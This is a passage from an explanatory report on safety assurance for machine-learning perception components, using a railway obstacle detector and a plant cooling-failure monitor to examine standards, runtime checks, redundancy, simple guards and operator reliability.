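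Inaccurate labels are a concern for the component that finds the rails in camera images, because one annotator may mark only the metal rails and another the whole track. Schnitzer and colleagues set three goals: a sound labelling process, a measurement of how accurate the labels are and how much errors matter, and an automatic search for suspicious labels. The labelling process must follow written guidelines, and annotators must pass a test on them. To measure accuracy, someone must review more than x% of the labels. To measure how much errors matter, the team must train one copy of the model on accurate labels and another on deliberately corrupted ones, and show that their performance differs by no more than a threshold ε.

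A written argument can also meet a requirement. For example, Schnitzer and colleagues leave out deliberate attacks on the camera images because these were very unlikely according to the project's risk analysis. Experts must approve this reasoning, and a reviewer who disagrees can see what to challenge.

Zeller and Schnitzer report how the project dealt with each of its 22 concerns.

| How the project dealt with the concern | Concerns |
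|---|---|
| Metrics and tests on the data or model | Biased data; inaccurate labels; too little data for some cases; poor division into training and test data; over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness |
| Reviews and documents | Inadequate definition of the operating domain; poorly planned performance requirements; insufficient development records; wrong degree of transparency; untrustworthy data sources; poor understanding of the data; poor model design |
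| Ordinary software practice, hardware tests and field tests | Integration problems; hardware problems; problems with operational data |
| Not shown to be under control | Problems with synthetic data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty; data drift |
| Not relevant to this train | Concept drift |

Concept drift means that the correct answer for a given input changes over time. The project ruled it out because people and other obstacles won't change much during the life of a train.

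The project left the four concerns unresolved for different reasons. For synthetic data, Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that adequately shows that the gap between artificial and real images is harmless. The project lacked a way to identify corner cases (rare or unusual situations within the operating domain) for testing the detector. It also needed a reliable way to recognise situations absent from the training data. It did no work on uncertainty. Methods exist for detecting data drift, a change in the inputs over time, but the project had not applied them to its train.

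Research might close some of these gaps, and ordinary engineering work might close others. But all of them are serious for an obstacle detector, because dangerous obstacles are rare and varied and developers have to simulate many of them. The project could show that its labels and documents were in order more easily than it could show how the detector would cope with an unfamiliar obstacle.

Even where the project had a metric, experts usually had to decide what result was good enough. Zeller and Schnitzer explain that nobody may be able to determine how much a concern affects the safety of the whole train. They recommend that railway experts, safety engineers and AI specialists set the thresholds together. In the worked examples, Schnitzer and colleagues use letters instead of numbers for all the thresholds. Two competent teams could therefore choose different values, so a model might pass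 with one team and fail with the other.

A requirement can also be precise and still allow a bad model. One of the requirements for synthetic data is

|performance on real images − performance on synthetic images| ≤ ε

A detector that performed equally badly on real and synthetic images would meet this requirement. Schnitzer and colleagues add a second check, which compares how the network's neurons respond to each, but they don't claim that the two checks together are enough. The team would still need a separate requirement for how well the detector performs.

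### What the standards ask for

The standards for AI in safety functions require many of the same records. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles. Carmakers use it with two older standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, for instance because a camera can't see well enough. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the ISO 26262 development cycle by adding safety requirements specific to the AI system.

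*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what developers should derive those requirements from, including the system's function, the safety requirements assigned to the AI, a definition of its possible inputs and any weaknesses that appear in operation. ISO also covers data quality, system architecture, software tools, testing and the evidence for an assurance argument. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through the steps for an object detector to show how they fit together.

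Zeller and Schnitzer point out that ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't specify which AI safety requirements a system must meet. A carmaker therefore has to set and justify its own limit on missed pedestrians. This is reasonable, since the right limit depends on the rest of the vehicle, but a buyer who is told that a detector was "developed to ISO/PAS 8800" still doesn't know how often it misses people.

The corresponding document for industry in general is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no binding requirements. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against failures of AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. The plant's monitor belongs to the first group if the owner relies on its alarm for safety.

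ISO and IEC are preparing a three-part successor, TS 22440. According to its German entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part will set requirements for processes, methods and architectures, which engineers are meant to use with existing functional safety standards. The second part will give guidance, and the third, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will contain examples. The comment period on the third part's draft ended in April 2026. TR 5469 was still current in August 2026, so the plant's owner had guidance to follow but no finished set of requirements.

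### Good process and failure rates

A team can follow every step of a good process and still produce a monitor that misses too many demands. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that addressing all the concerns gives no estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm. To estimate that from process evidence, an assessor would need to know how often monitors developed in the same way had stayed within their limits in operation.

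There is little such experience to draw on. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating AMLAS through case studies, which they expect to provide qualitative insights. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of ways to document, audit and monitor machine learning in use. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but few evaluated them under realistic production conditions. Even a perfect record on a handful of earlier projects would be weak evidence, as Littlewood and Strigini's calculation showed.

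Neither AMLAS nor the Landscape provides any basis for reducing testing by using good documentation as the prior belief in a conservative Bayesian argument. In the earlier example, if the plant's owner went from 50% to 90% sure that the monitor met its engineering goal because the documents looked thorough, the owner would be using them in place of 487 of the 653 test demands.

Process evidence can show that a test result applies to the installed monitor. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the installed model is not the one the engineers tested, and the owner has no idea how well a different model would work. Then no amount of testing can justify more than 90% confidence in the installed monitor. A matching checksum removes that limit, although it doesn't make the monitor better at detecting faults. Other records deal with other doubts about the 598 demands.

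| Doubt about the plant's test result | Record that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Is 0.5% the right limit? | The hazard analysis, with the demand rate and the shares given to the trip and the operator |
| Did the developers tune the monitor on the test demands? | The date they froze the model and a log of who had access to the data |
| Is the installed model the tested one? | The checksum and the results from the control-room computer |
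| Does the plant still match the test conditions? | The list of assumptions, such as the type of pump, and the name of the person who checks them |

Bad records can reduce confidence more than good records can raise it. A clean access log leaves the upper bound on the miss rate at 0.5%. If the log shows that the developers had 200 of the 598 demands during training, those 200 no longer count, and the remaining 398 support a bound of only 0.75%. Process evidence is therefore most useful when someone is looking for mistakes in it, as the reviewers of SMIRK's requirements were.

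Even perfect records leave some doubts. Of the plant's 598 demands, 498 came from a simulator, and safe.trAIn could not show that synthetic data can adequately replace real data. The owner can record the assumption that simulated cooling failures resemble real ones, the reasons for it and the name of the person who accepted it. If the assumption is wrong, the monitor may still miss the next real failure, and something else will have to stop the accident.

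## Safeguards around the monitor

When the plant's monitor misses a cooling failure, only the automatic trip can still prevent an accident. The owner could add other safeguards, such as a second detector or a component that checks the monitor. The assurance case has to state what each added safeguard contributes and why it would still work when the monitor fails.

### Three claims about failure

In its March 2026 report for the UK nuclear regulator, Adelard describes three claims that can justify using an AI component that will sometimes fail. The first is that its failures can't cause a hazard, the second is that other components prevent any hazard those failures could cause, and the third is that the AI removes larger risks than it adds. Most systems need different claims for different hazards.

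To claim that failures are tolerable, the owner has to show that the system stays safe whatever the AI outputs. This requires knowing every possible output, which is realistic only if there are few of them or something physically limits them. For example, an AI component could control a valve with a mechanical stop that keeps it from opening dangerously far. But a random number generator would be equally safe behind that stop, so Adelard also expects evidence that the AI does the job better than conventional equipment. The claim doesn't work for the plant's monitor, even though it has only two outputs, because "no alarm" during a cooling failure is harmless only if the trip works.

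A better claim for the plant is that other components prevent the hazard. The owner has to show that those components detect the problem and can bring the plant to a safe state in time. The trip does both without information about whether the monitor is right. Adelard doubts that a conventional component could usually take over the AI's task, so the fallback is normally a safe state or a person.

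To claim that the AI removes larger risks, the owner has to compare the plant with and without it. With the trip alone, the plant would have about one accident per century. An alarm path that worked only half the time would reduce that to one in 200 years, which is still 50 times the permitted rate. The owner can therefore use this claim to support installing the monitor, but not to excuse missing the safety target. The comparison also has to include new problems, such as unnecessary shutdowns, which Adelard says may cancel the benefit.

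### Checking the monitor while it runs

Adelard distinguishes environment, health and behaviour checks at runtime. When a check detects a problem at the plant, it could take the monitor out of service and prompt the operator to watch the instruments, or it could reduce the load on the process.

An environment check compares the monitor's inputs and surroundings with the operating domain. At the plant, it could confirm that every sensor is within its normal range and that the process is in a state covered by the tests. This is harder for a camera, because deciding whether an image meets a lighting requirement can itself be a difficult recognition task. Adelard suggests choosing a narrower domain that instruments can check, or changing the site, for instance by installing lamps.

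Even measurable limits can be wrong. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance used simulated drives to refine the limits on light, fog, rain and speed for their self-parking car, but the resulting rules contradict each other. For some combinations of light and fog, one rule puts a car at 60 km/h in light rain inside the operating domain and another puts it outside.

A health check examines the model's internal state for signs that the model is uncertain or working outside its competence. Many models produce a confidence value, which may come from the strength of the output signal or from the output's stability under small changes to the input. Adelard warns that this value is at best an approximation. It should not be interpreted as a probability or used in a reliability calculation. When a monitor reports 99% confidence in "no alarm", it may be wrong much more often than 1 time in 100. Developers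 can still use the value as one input to an uncertainty wrapper, which relies on measured error rates. Health checks also tend to share the model's weaknesses, because they are part of the model or depend on its outputs.

A behaviour check reads the outputs and blocks any that fall outside limits known to be safe. It works well for an AI controller that might request a dangerous valve position. It is much less useful for a monitor, because both "alarm" and "no alarm" are normal outputs. The check could detect an output that flickers or has stopped updating, but it could recognise a wrong "no alarm" only by detecting the cooling failure itself, which would make it a second monitor.

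All these checks can also reduce protection by taking a working monitor out of service. If the plant's monitor is out of service during 2% of cooling failures and nothing replaces it, the alarm path fails on at least 2% of demands, twice its limit, even if the monitor works perfectly the rest of the time.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

No list of measurable limits can cover everything that might confuse a model, so researchers have developed out-of-distribution detectors, which compare each new input with the training data. Adelard concludes that, for now, these detectors should not be "heavily relied upon". They learn what is normal from the training data, so if those data don't match real operation, both the model and the detector may be wrong. Adelard recommends making the model more robust and using the hazard analysis to work out what would happen if an unfamiliar input went unnoticed.

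Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the more basic objection that many detectors don't measure unfamiliarity itself. These detectors treat an input as unfamiliar if the model is uncertain about it, or if the model's internal representation of it is far from those of the training examples. But a model can be uncertain about a familiar input, such as a person half hidden behind a pillar, and confident about an object it has never seen. Li and colleagues find that this mismatch causes errors that larger models and more data don't remove.

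An experiment on aircraft landings shows how much runtime checks can achieve in practice. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a runway detector on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training. It made an error on 20.2% of the images, counting a badly placed outline as an error. They added three checks:

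- The position check compares the aircraft's position and angle with the permitted landing approach.
- The appearance check compares brightness, colour saturation and two other image properties with those of the training images.
- The internal check compares values inside the detector with those recorded during correct detections.

The last column of the table shows what would remain if a check rejected the same number of images at random.

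| Check | Images rejected | Correct results rejected | Undetected errors left | Errors left by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Position | 20.5% | 15.9% | 15.6% | 16.1% |
| Appearance | 19.1% | 15.0% | 16.1% | 16.3% |
| Internal | 10.6% | 6.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 31.1% | 10.5% | 12.0% |

All percentages are shares of the full test set. Together, the checks nearly halved the undetected errors, but mostly because they rejected so many images. Only the internal check did clearly better than chance. The other two look for unusual inputs, most of which the detector handled correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that the checks still reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

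They also tested the appearance and internal checks on artificially degraded images. With heavy noise, the detector made errors on 81.6% of images, and the appearance check rejected every image. With a moderate blur resembling frosted glass, the detector made errors on 38.6% of images, but the appearance check rejected only 19.4%, about the same share as without the blur. Evidently the blur hardly changed the four properties that the check measures.

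The internal check failed in heavy noise, leaving errors undetected on 76.9% of images. It examines only the runways that the detector reports, so it probably had nothing to examine when the detector reported none. This would be a serious weakness in a check on a monitor, because a monitor reports nothing when it misses something.

A check can instead learn to predict misses directly. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained such a check for a detector that finds 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. The check compares the detector's internal values with those of a separate, general-purpose image model, and it learned from examples which combinations go with a missed person. The researchers set its threshold so that it would reject about 5% of the images where the detector had found everyone.

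In the images that the check accepted, the detector found 84.5% of people and missed the other 15.5% without any warning. This was the best result; three detectors of unfamiliar inputs, adapted to the same task, raised the share found only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. Training the check on actual misses therefore helped a great deal, but it helped less in new conditions. On images with rain, snow or fog, the trained check raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six kinds of unfamiliar image, including sketches and tattoos, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%.

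False alarms matter more in operation than in many published comparisons because a plant or robot works normally nearly all the time. *RAPT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, allowed false alarms in only 0.5% of simulated runs. At that setting, several existing methods became much less sensitive, although they had separated normal from abnormal behaviour reasonably well overall. The study's own method scored 34 percentage points higher than the best of them.

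The runtime check in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) caught 29 of 31 perception failures that the system had not reported, and raised no false alarms in 100 normal runs. With only 31 failures tested, the check could still miss up to 19% of such failures, at 95% confidence. The study gives an upper limit of 3.6% for false alarms per run. If one run represented a day at the plant, that would allow up to 13 false alarms a year.

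Results like these are also hard to transfer to another site. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that a detector's performance depends heavily on which unfamiliar examples the testers choose, and that few researchers have verified these detectors for safety-critical uses. The plant's owner could install a detector as an extra precaution, but should still count every cooling failure outside the operating domain as a miss.

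### Several detectors and a vote

Another safeguard is redundancy, in which several detectors do the same job. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculate what redundancy could achieve on a freight train with no staff on board, travelling at up to 120 km/h. Their target is fewer than 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, the limit for SIL 3.

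The basic unit is a channel, a camera with software that looks for obstacles. From published results, they conclude that the best channels still miss at least 2% of obstacles, and they use 4% in their main example. They then combine two channels in a module, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. A component called a voter reports an obstacle if either channel does. If the channels fail independently, the module misses an obstacle with probability

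4% × 4% = 0.16%

The complete system has three modules and another voter, which brakes the train unless all three modules agree that the track is clear. An obstacle goes unreported only if all six channels miss it. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that the train meets an obstacle or has degraded camera images twice a day. The table uses that rate and adds a single channel and a majority vote between the modules for comparison.

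| Arrangement | Probability of a miss per demand | Misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module of two channels | 0.16% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three modules, majority vote | 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules, all must agree that the track is clear | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Gleirscher and colleagues report a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for one module. Their formula gives a different figure, but both are far above the target. With three modules that must all agree, the calculated rate is almost 300 times below the target.

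The voting rule also affects false alarms. With a majority vote, a single faulty module can't stop the train, but the miss rate is six times the target. When all modules must agree, a false alarm in any of the six channels brakes the train. If each channel raised one every 1,000 hours, at different times, the train would brake needlessly about once every 167 hours of running. The assessment covers only situations with an obstacle or degraded images, so it doesn't estimate how often needless braking would occur.

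The very low miss rate depends on the channels failing independently. Gleirscher and colleagues support this in several ways, including a separate camera, processor, wiring and power supply for each channel in a module. Fog, snow or a sandstorm could still blind all the cameras at once, which would be a common-cause failure. They assume that at least one of the two channels will detect that its images are useless and raise a fault, which stops the train. That is plausible when the image is completely white, but light fog is more difficult. In the runway experiment, the appearance check left undetected errors on 15.3% of lightly fogged images.

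The two channels could also make the same recognition mistakes. To check for this, Gleirscher and colleagues propose identifying which pixels each channel relied on and testing statistically whether the two sets are independent. If they are, the calculation treats the misses as independent too, which doesn't follow, because two programs can use different parts of an image and both miss a dark obstacle in a dark cutting. The three modules must also be independent of one another, and the calculation assumes they are because they would use different training and different software.

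A small amount of dependence between the channels would invalidate this result. At two demands a day, the target allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle about once in 830,000 demands. If 1 obstacle in 1,000 were hard enough for all six to miss, the rate of joint misses would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 800 times the target. Testing alone would require about 2.5 million independent obstacles without a joint miss to show that such obstacles are rare enough.

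Training several versions of the same model may not provide enough variety because, as Adelard notes, mistakes in the requirements or training data can affect them all. The railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults, so Gleirscher and colleagues would seek approval under UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products.

### Simpler guards

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, accept that different detectors working together are usually more reliable than one, but they object to multiplying the failure probabilities. Two systems that each fail on 1 demand in 10,000 would fail together on 1 in 100 million if they were independent, but some situations are hard for every system. Their example is a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car threw under a driverless taxi. They see no feasible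 way to prove independence, though engineers can gain modest confidence in it and look for evidence against it.

Combining different detectors can also introduce new faults. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car's sensors detected a woman walking her bicycle for more than five seconds before the car hit and killed her. The system kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other or unknown object, so it never correctly predicted her path.

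Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend placing as little trust as possible in the learned parts and adding a guard, a simpler component that checks or overrides them. The strongest designs end with a guard that uses no machine learning, so engineers can assure it by conventional methods. For example, an AI system could fly a drone while an ordinary navigation system checks that it stays within a permitted area. If the drone leaves, a conventional guidance system takes control, so the argument that the drone stays in the area doesn't depend on the AI.

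A simple guard often can't judge a task that needs machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise this problem for self-driving cars. A guard that brakes when radar detects something ahead is simple enough to assure, but it covers only some accidents. They cite tests in which existing automatic brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. A guard with learned perception could cover more, but it would have the same assurance problem as the car. If the guard also uses the car's picture of its surroundings, both will miss any pedestrian absent from that picture.

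Their compromise is to use several layers, as nuclear plants do. A learned system drives the car, and a second learned system, preferably with its own perception, looks only for danger. A conventional emergency system provides the final protection. The second learned system can't support a strong safety claim, but it can make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate.

The objection is weaker when the guard can use a simpler check than the AI. The plant's trip can't detect the start of a cooling failure, but it can measure whether the process has become too hot, which is enough because the temperature rises before anyone is in danger. A light barrier can't distinguish a worker from a pallet, but stopping the machine for either is safe. On open track, the simpler check might be whether anything solid is ahead, but the guard would have to make it from several hundred metres away,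 without stopping the train for every branch beside the line. The objection is still strong for this kind of task.

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, argue that engineers give up too easily on conventional guards. They say that if an independent safety function can prevent the accident, AI failures are mainly a reliability problem. For example, they suggest keeping a car in its lane by burying a cable in the road for a simple sensor to follow. This would be easy to assure, but every road the car uses would need a cable.

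Reliability also affects safety, because the safety function itself sometimes fails. If a learned controller at the plant triggered the trip five extra times a year, and the trip failed on 1 demand in 100, the controller would add an average of one accident every 20 years. Winther and Fredriksen would limit such demands by keeping the old controller as a backup, with a separate component to return control to it when the AI moved the process too far from normal. If the plant had no independent safety function, they would require evidence that this handover happens before the process becomes unsafe, that the old controller can then keep it safe, and that neither the AI nor the switching component can interfere with the old controller. The plant's monitor only raises alarms, so it wouldn't cause extra demands unless an operator disturbed the cooling while responding to a false alarm.

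### A shared sensor at the plant

The calculation of the plant's reliability goal assumed that the alarm path and the trip fail independently, each on 1 demand in 100. Suppose both actually use the same temperature sensor, and on 1 demand in 1,000 a fault in it disables both. The monitor sees a normal temperature and raises no alarm, and the trip sees the same reading and doesn't act. On the other 999 demands, the two still fail independently. With one demand a year, the accident rate is

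1/1,000 + 999/1,000 × (1/100 × 1/100) ≈ 0.0011 per year

This is about one accident in 909 years, or eleven times the target rate of one in 10,000 years. Improving the monitor would hardly help, because the shared fault alone would cause ten times the permitted number of accidents even if the alarm path never failed for any other reason.

The owner can give the trip its own sensor, cable and power supply. Two sensors of the same type may still fail together if one technician miscalibrates both, so it would help to use different types and have different people calibrate them. A runtime check could compare the two readings and warn the operator when they disagree.

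The owner also has to reserve part of the safety target for any remaining common causes. Suppose they are allotted half of the permitted accident rate. Shared faults may then occur on no more than 1 demand in 20,000. Engineering analysis has to show that this limit is met, because the plant could never observe enough demands to measure the rate. The other half allows the alarm path to fail on only 1 demand in 200, instead of 1 in 100. If the monitor and the operator share that allowance equally, each may fail on 1 demand in 400, and the monitor's test grows from 598 demands without a miss to 1,197.

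## The people who act on the alarm

An alarm in the control room doesn't restore the cooling. The operator still has to respond within ten minutes. If the monitor misses a proportion m of cooling failures, and the operator fails to act in time on a proportion h of genuine alarms, the alarm path fails with probability

m + (1 − m) × h

The operator can't mishandle an alarm that was never raised, so h applies only to the failures that the monitor reports. The table keeps the monitor at its limit of 0.5% and varies h.

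| Operator fails on (h) | Alarm path fails on | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of alarms | 10.5% of demands | about 960 years |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 6,700 years |
| 0.4% | 0.9% | about 11,100 years |

The alarm path may fail on at most 1% of demands. To meet that goal, the operator's failure rate per alarm, h, can be no higher than just over 0.5%, so a rate of 0.4% is acceptable but 1% is not. An h at the limit leaves no margin for shared faults.

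### What a plant can claim for its operators

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises in *Control systems*, its guidance for sites with major hazards, that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action on 1 demand in 10. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, 1 in 100 may be achievable. These rules of thumb date from when parts of IEC 61508 were still drafts. Still, an owner who claims a failure rate of 0.4%, two and a half times lower than HSE's best case, has to explain why operators in this control room fail so rarely.

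HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, updated in 2020, also treats the alarm and the operator as one safety function, which includes the sensors, the alarm display, the operator's response and any equipment the operator uses to respond. If the function reduces risk by more than a factor of ten, it counts as a safety instrumented system, and stricter standards apply. The plant's alarm path has to reduce risk by a factor of 100, so its operators are part of a safety instrumented system.

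For such alarms, *Control systems* recommends a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same. This is difficult for a learned monitor, because its alarm means only that the readings resemble the start of a cooling failure. There may be a worn pump, a stuck valve or no fault, and each case needs a different response. The owner could instead tell operators to bring the process to a safe condition after every alarm without looking for the cause. That would be quicker and more reliable, but every false alarm would interrupt production.

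### Estimating the operator's failure rate

An estimate of h should start with a task analysis, which breaks the response into steps and records the information, equipment and time each step needs. ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), a guide for inspectors at the UK's nuclear regulator, makes that analysis the basis for any error probability. A nuclear operator can rely on a human action in its safety case only if people have enough time, adequate information to diagnose the fault, written procedures that they follow, and suitable training.

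Suppose the plant's task analysis finds that an average operator needs five minutes to identify the fault and three to deal with it. That leaves two of the ten minutes available, which an operator away from the desk could easily use up.

ONR also expects the analysis to cover mistakes made before the alarm. A technician might miscalibrate a temperature sensor months earlier, or an operator might start the cooling failure by closing the wrong valve. At the plant, these mistakes belong in the estimates of shared faults and the demand rate.

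Human reliability analysis then turns the description of the task into a probability. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains one such five-step method for risk analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

1. Decide whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, including a quick decision to act.
2. Rate eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and how well the organisation manages the work.
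3. Multiply the base error rates by the values that the method assigns to these ratings.
4. Adjust the result if an earlier error makes this one more likely.
5. Check that the result isn't below the minimum that the method allows.

The online summary *SPAR-H* lists base rates of 1 error in 100 for diagnosis and 1 in 1,000 for action. Whaley and colleagues, citing Boring and Blackman's *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (2007), note that the action rate comes from simple tasks such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Most real tasks involve more thought, so analysts normally add the two rates. For the plant's operator, this gives an error rate of 1.1% before any adjustment, and the alarm path would fail on 1.6% of demands.

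To get h down to 0.4%, favourable ratings would have to reduce diagnosis errors from 1% to 0.3%. The owner can't get this reduction from the time rating, because SPAR-H gives credit for extra diagnosis time only when more than 30 minutes are available. It would have to come from factors such as training, procedures or the display. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to adjust a factor only if they have enough information about it and it affects performance. They also warn against counting one problem twice, for instance by marking a task down as complex and then marking it down again because complex tasks take longer.

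A newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, divides the response into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. This would help the plant's owner decide what to improve, because an operator who doesn't hear the alarm needs a different remedy from one who hears it and assumes it is false.

The results of any of these methods are very uncertain. HSE warns that human reliability analysis needs experts and is prone to user error. For train drivers facing unclear obstacles, two methods gave error rates that differed by a factor of up to 100. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023), which combines AI failures and human errors in a single risk analysis, therefore uses upper and lower limits for each probability and calculates a best and a worst case. If the plant's figure of 0.4% could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, h lies between 0.13% and 1.2%.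 The alarm path then fails on 0.6% to 1.7% of demands, so the owner can't tell whether the plant meets its 1% goal.

Simulator trials measure the response directly, but like tests of the monitor, they require many trials to demonstrate a low failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that h is below 0.4%, the owner would need 748 independent trials without a failure. If twelve operators each do four trials a year, a year without a failure supports only a claim that h is below about 6%. Even that claim is too strong, because four trials with the same person are not independent.

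Operators in a simulator also expect something to go wrong. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) raise this problem in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, which discusses trials of software that helps doctors find breast cancer on X-rays. Fewer than 1% of the women screened have cancer, but the trials use a much higher proportion to keep the work manageable, and this may change how the doctors read the images. Simulator trials are therefore better for finding unclear instructions or a lack of time than for proving a low failure rate.

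### False alarms

Suppose the plant's monitor makes one decision a minute and wrongly raises an alarm on 1 decision in 10,000. Over the 525,600 minutes in a year, it raises about 53 false alarms and one genuine one. An operator who assumed that every alarm was false would be right 98% of the time.

At ten minutes each, 53 false alarms take up only about nine hours a year, but what operators learn from them matters more than the workload. If five crews share the shifts equally, each crew gets about eleven false alarms a year and one genuine alarm every five years, so some operators will change jobs without ever seeing a genuine alarm.

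Operators also have to notice the monitor's alarms among many others. The Energy Institute (2011) reports that petrochemical plants averaged 1,500 alarms a day, with peaks of 180 in ten minutes, against a recommended 144 a day. At a plant like that, only about 1 alarm in 10,000 would come from the monitor. Giving the monitor's alarms the highest priority, as HSE recommends for safety alarms, would help less than it should, because 35% of alarms at the petrochemical plants had high priority, compared with 5% in a well-run control room.

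Suppose lowering the alarm threshold cuts the plant's misses from 0.5% to 0.1% but raises false alarms to 1 decision in 1,000, or about ten a week. If operators still failed on only 0.4% of genuine alarms, the alarm path's failure rate would fall from 0.9% to 0.5%. But if the extra false alarms made them fail on 2%, it would rise to 2.1%. The lower threshold is an improvement only if h stays below 0.8%, but a test of the monitor alone would make it look better whatever the value of h.

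The monitor can also produce fewer false alarms by raising the alarm only when three decisions in a row indicate a cooling failure. Many brief disturbances will then go unreported, but a genuine alarm will come two minutes later. Unless the monitor can recognise failures two minutes earlier, the average operator in the task analysis will have no time to spare.

Cancer-detection software provides some evidence of how false alarms affect people. The software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, and a doctor decides whether to call the patient back. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe how a correct mark can lose its value among many obviously false ones, because the doctor concludes that the marks on that image mean nothing. They found evidence that some doctors did worse with the software even on cases where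 it was right.

### Relying on the monitor too much

False alarms make people less likely to act on an alarm. People can also rely too much on the absence of an alarm, and the same operator may do both.

Alberdi and colleagues review experiments in which people monitored a simulated flight with help from an automated aid. The researchers told participants that the aid was imperfect and that the other instruments were completely reliable. Many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. Participants whose aid sometimes failed made more errors than people who had no aid. These participants were students, but an earlier study found the same kinds of error in pilots.

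Average results can hide the errors that a computer aid causes for some users. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 breast X-rays with and without computer help. Earlier research had found that such software helped or made no difference on average. In their own work on these aids, Alberdi and colleagues found that the software reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased them for others. A plant that reports only its operators' average performance could miss the same problem, for instance if the monitor helped new staff with pump failures but made experienced staff slower to notice a stuck valve.

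Alberdi and colleagues argue that people can make these errors without being complacent, even when they distrust the aid, although managers often blame complacency and respond with training. A doctor may search an image less thoroughly because checking the software's marks has taken up the available time, or may stop calling patients back for mildly suspicious features that the software hasn't marked. Making fewer callbacks is partly rational, since an unmarked area is less likely to be cancerous and the clinic can't call everyone back. Likewise, an operator who knows that the monitor catches 99.5% of cooling failures has a good reason to spend less time watching the pump, and training can't remove that reason.

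Designers could require people to record their own judgement before they see the computer's. Alberdi and colleagues point out that this might backfire, because the extra step adds to the time pressure that makes people search less. The requirement would also be no use at the plant, where nobody knows when the next demand will come.

All these experiments used older aids. Bye (2026) argues in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that existing methods of human reliability analysis can still work for AI, because errors depend on the person's role and not on how engineers built the aid. This is plausible for the plant's monitor, which gives the operator the same kind of alarm as older equipment, but less convincing for an assistant that discusses the fault in fluent sentences. In *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026)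 cite a warning from the researcher Endsley that the more naturally an AI communicates, the harder it is for people to judge how far to trust it.

### When a person also looks

In some systems, a person examines the same evidence as the machine instead of waiting for an alarm. Doctors who use cancer-detection software do this, and so might inspectors who check images of welds. The pair overlooks something only if both miss it, so it is tempting to multiply their miss rates. Strigini and colleagues show that the correct formula has another term:

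joint miss rate = machine's average miss rate × person's average miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures whether the machine and the person have trouble with the same cases. It is positive if cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. If it is zero, multiplying gives the right answer.

Suppose 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard. A reader misses 1% of the easy cases and 41% of the hard ones, or 5% overall. The table shows the results of pairing this reader with each of three possible machines, if the reader's misses and the machine's are independent within each group of cases.

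| Machine | Misses, easy cases | Misses, hard cases | Average | Product with reader's 5% | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weaknesses as the reader | 1% | 41% | 5% | 0.25% | 1.69% |
| Better on hard cases | 5.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.07% |
| Better on hard cases but worse overall | 10% | 5% | 9.5% | 0.48% | 0.30% |

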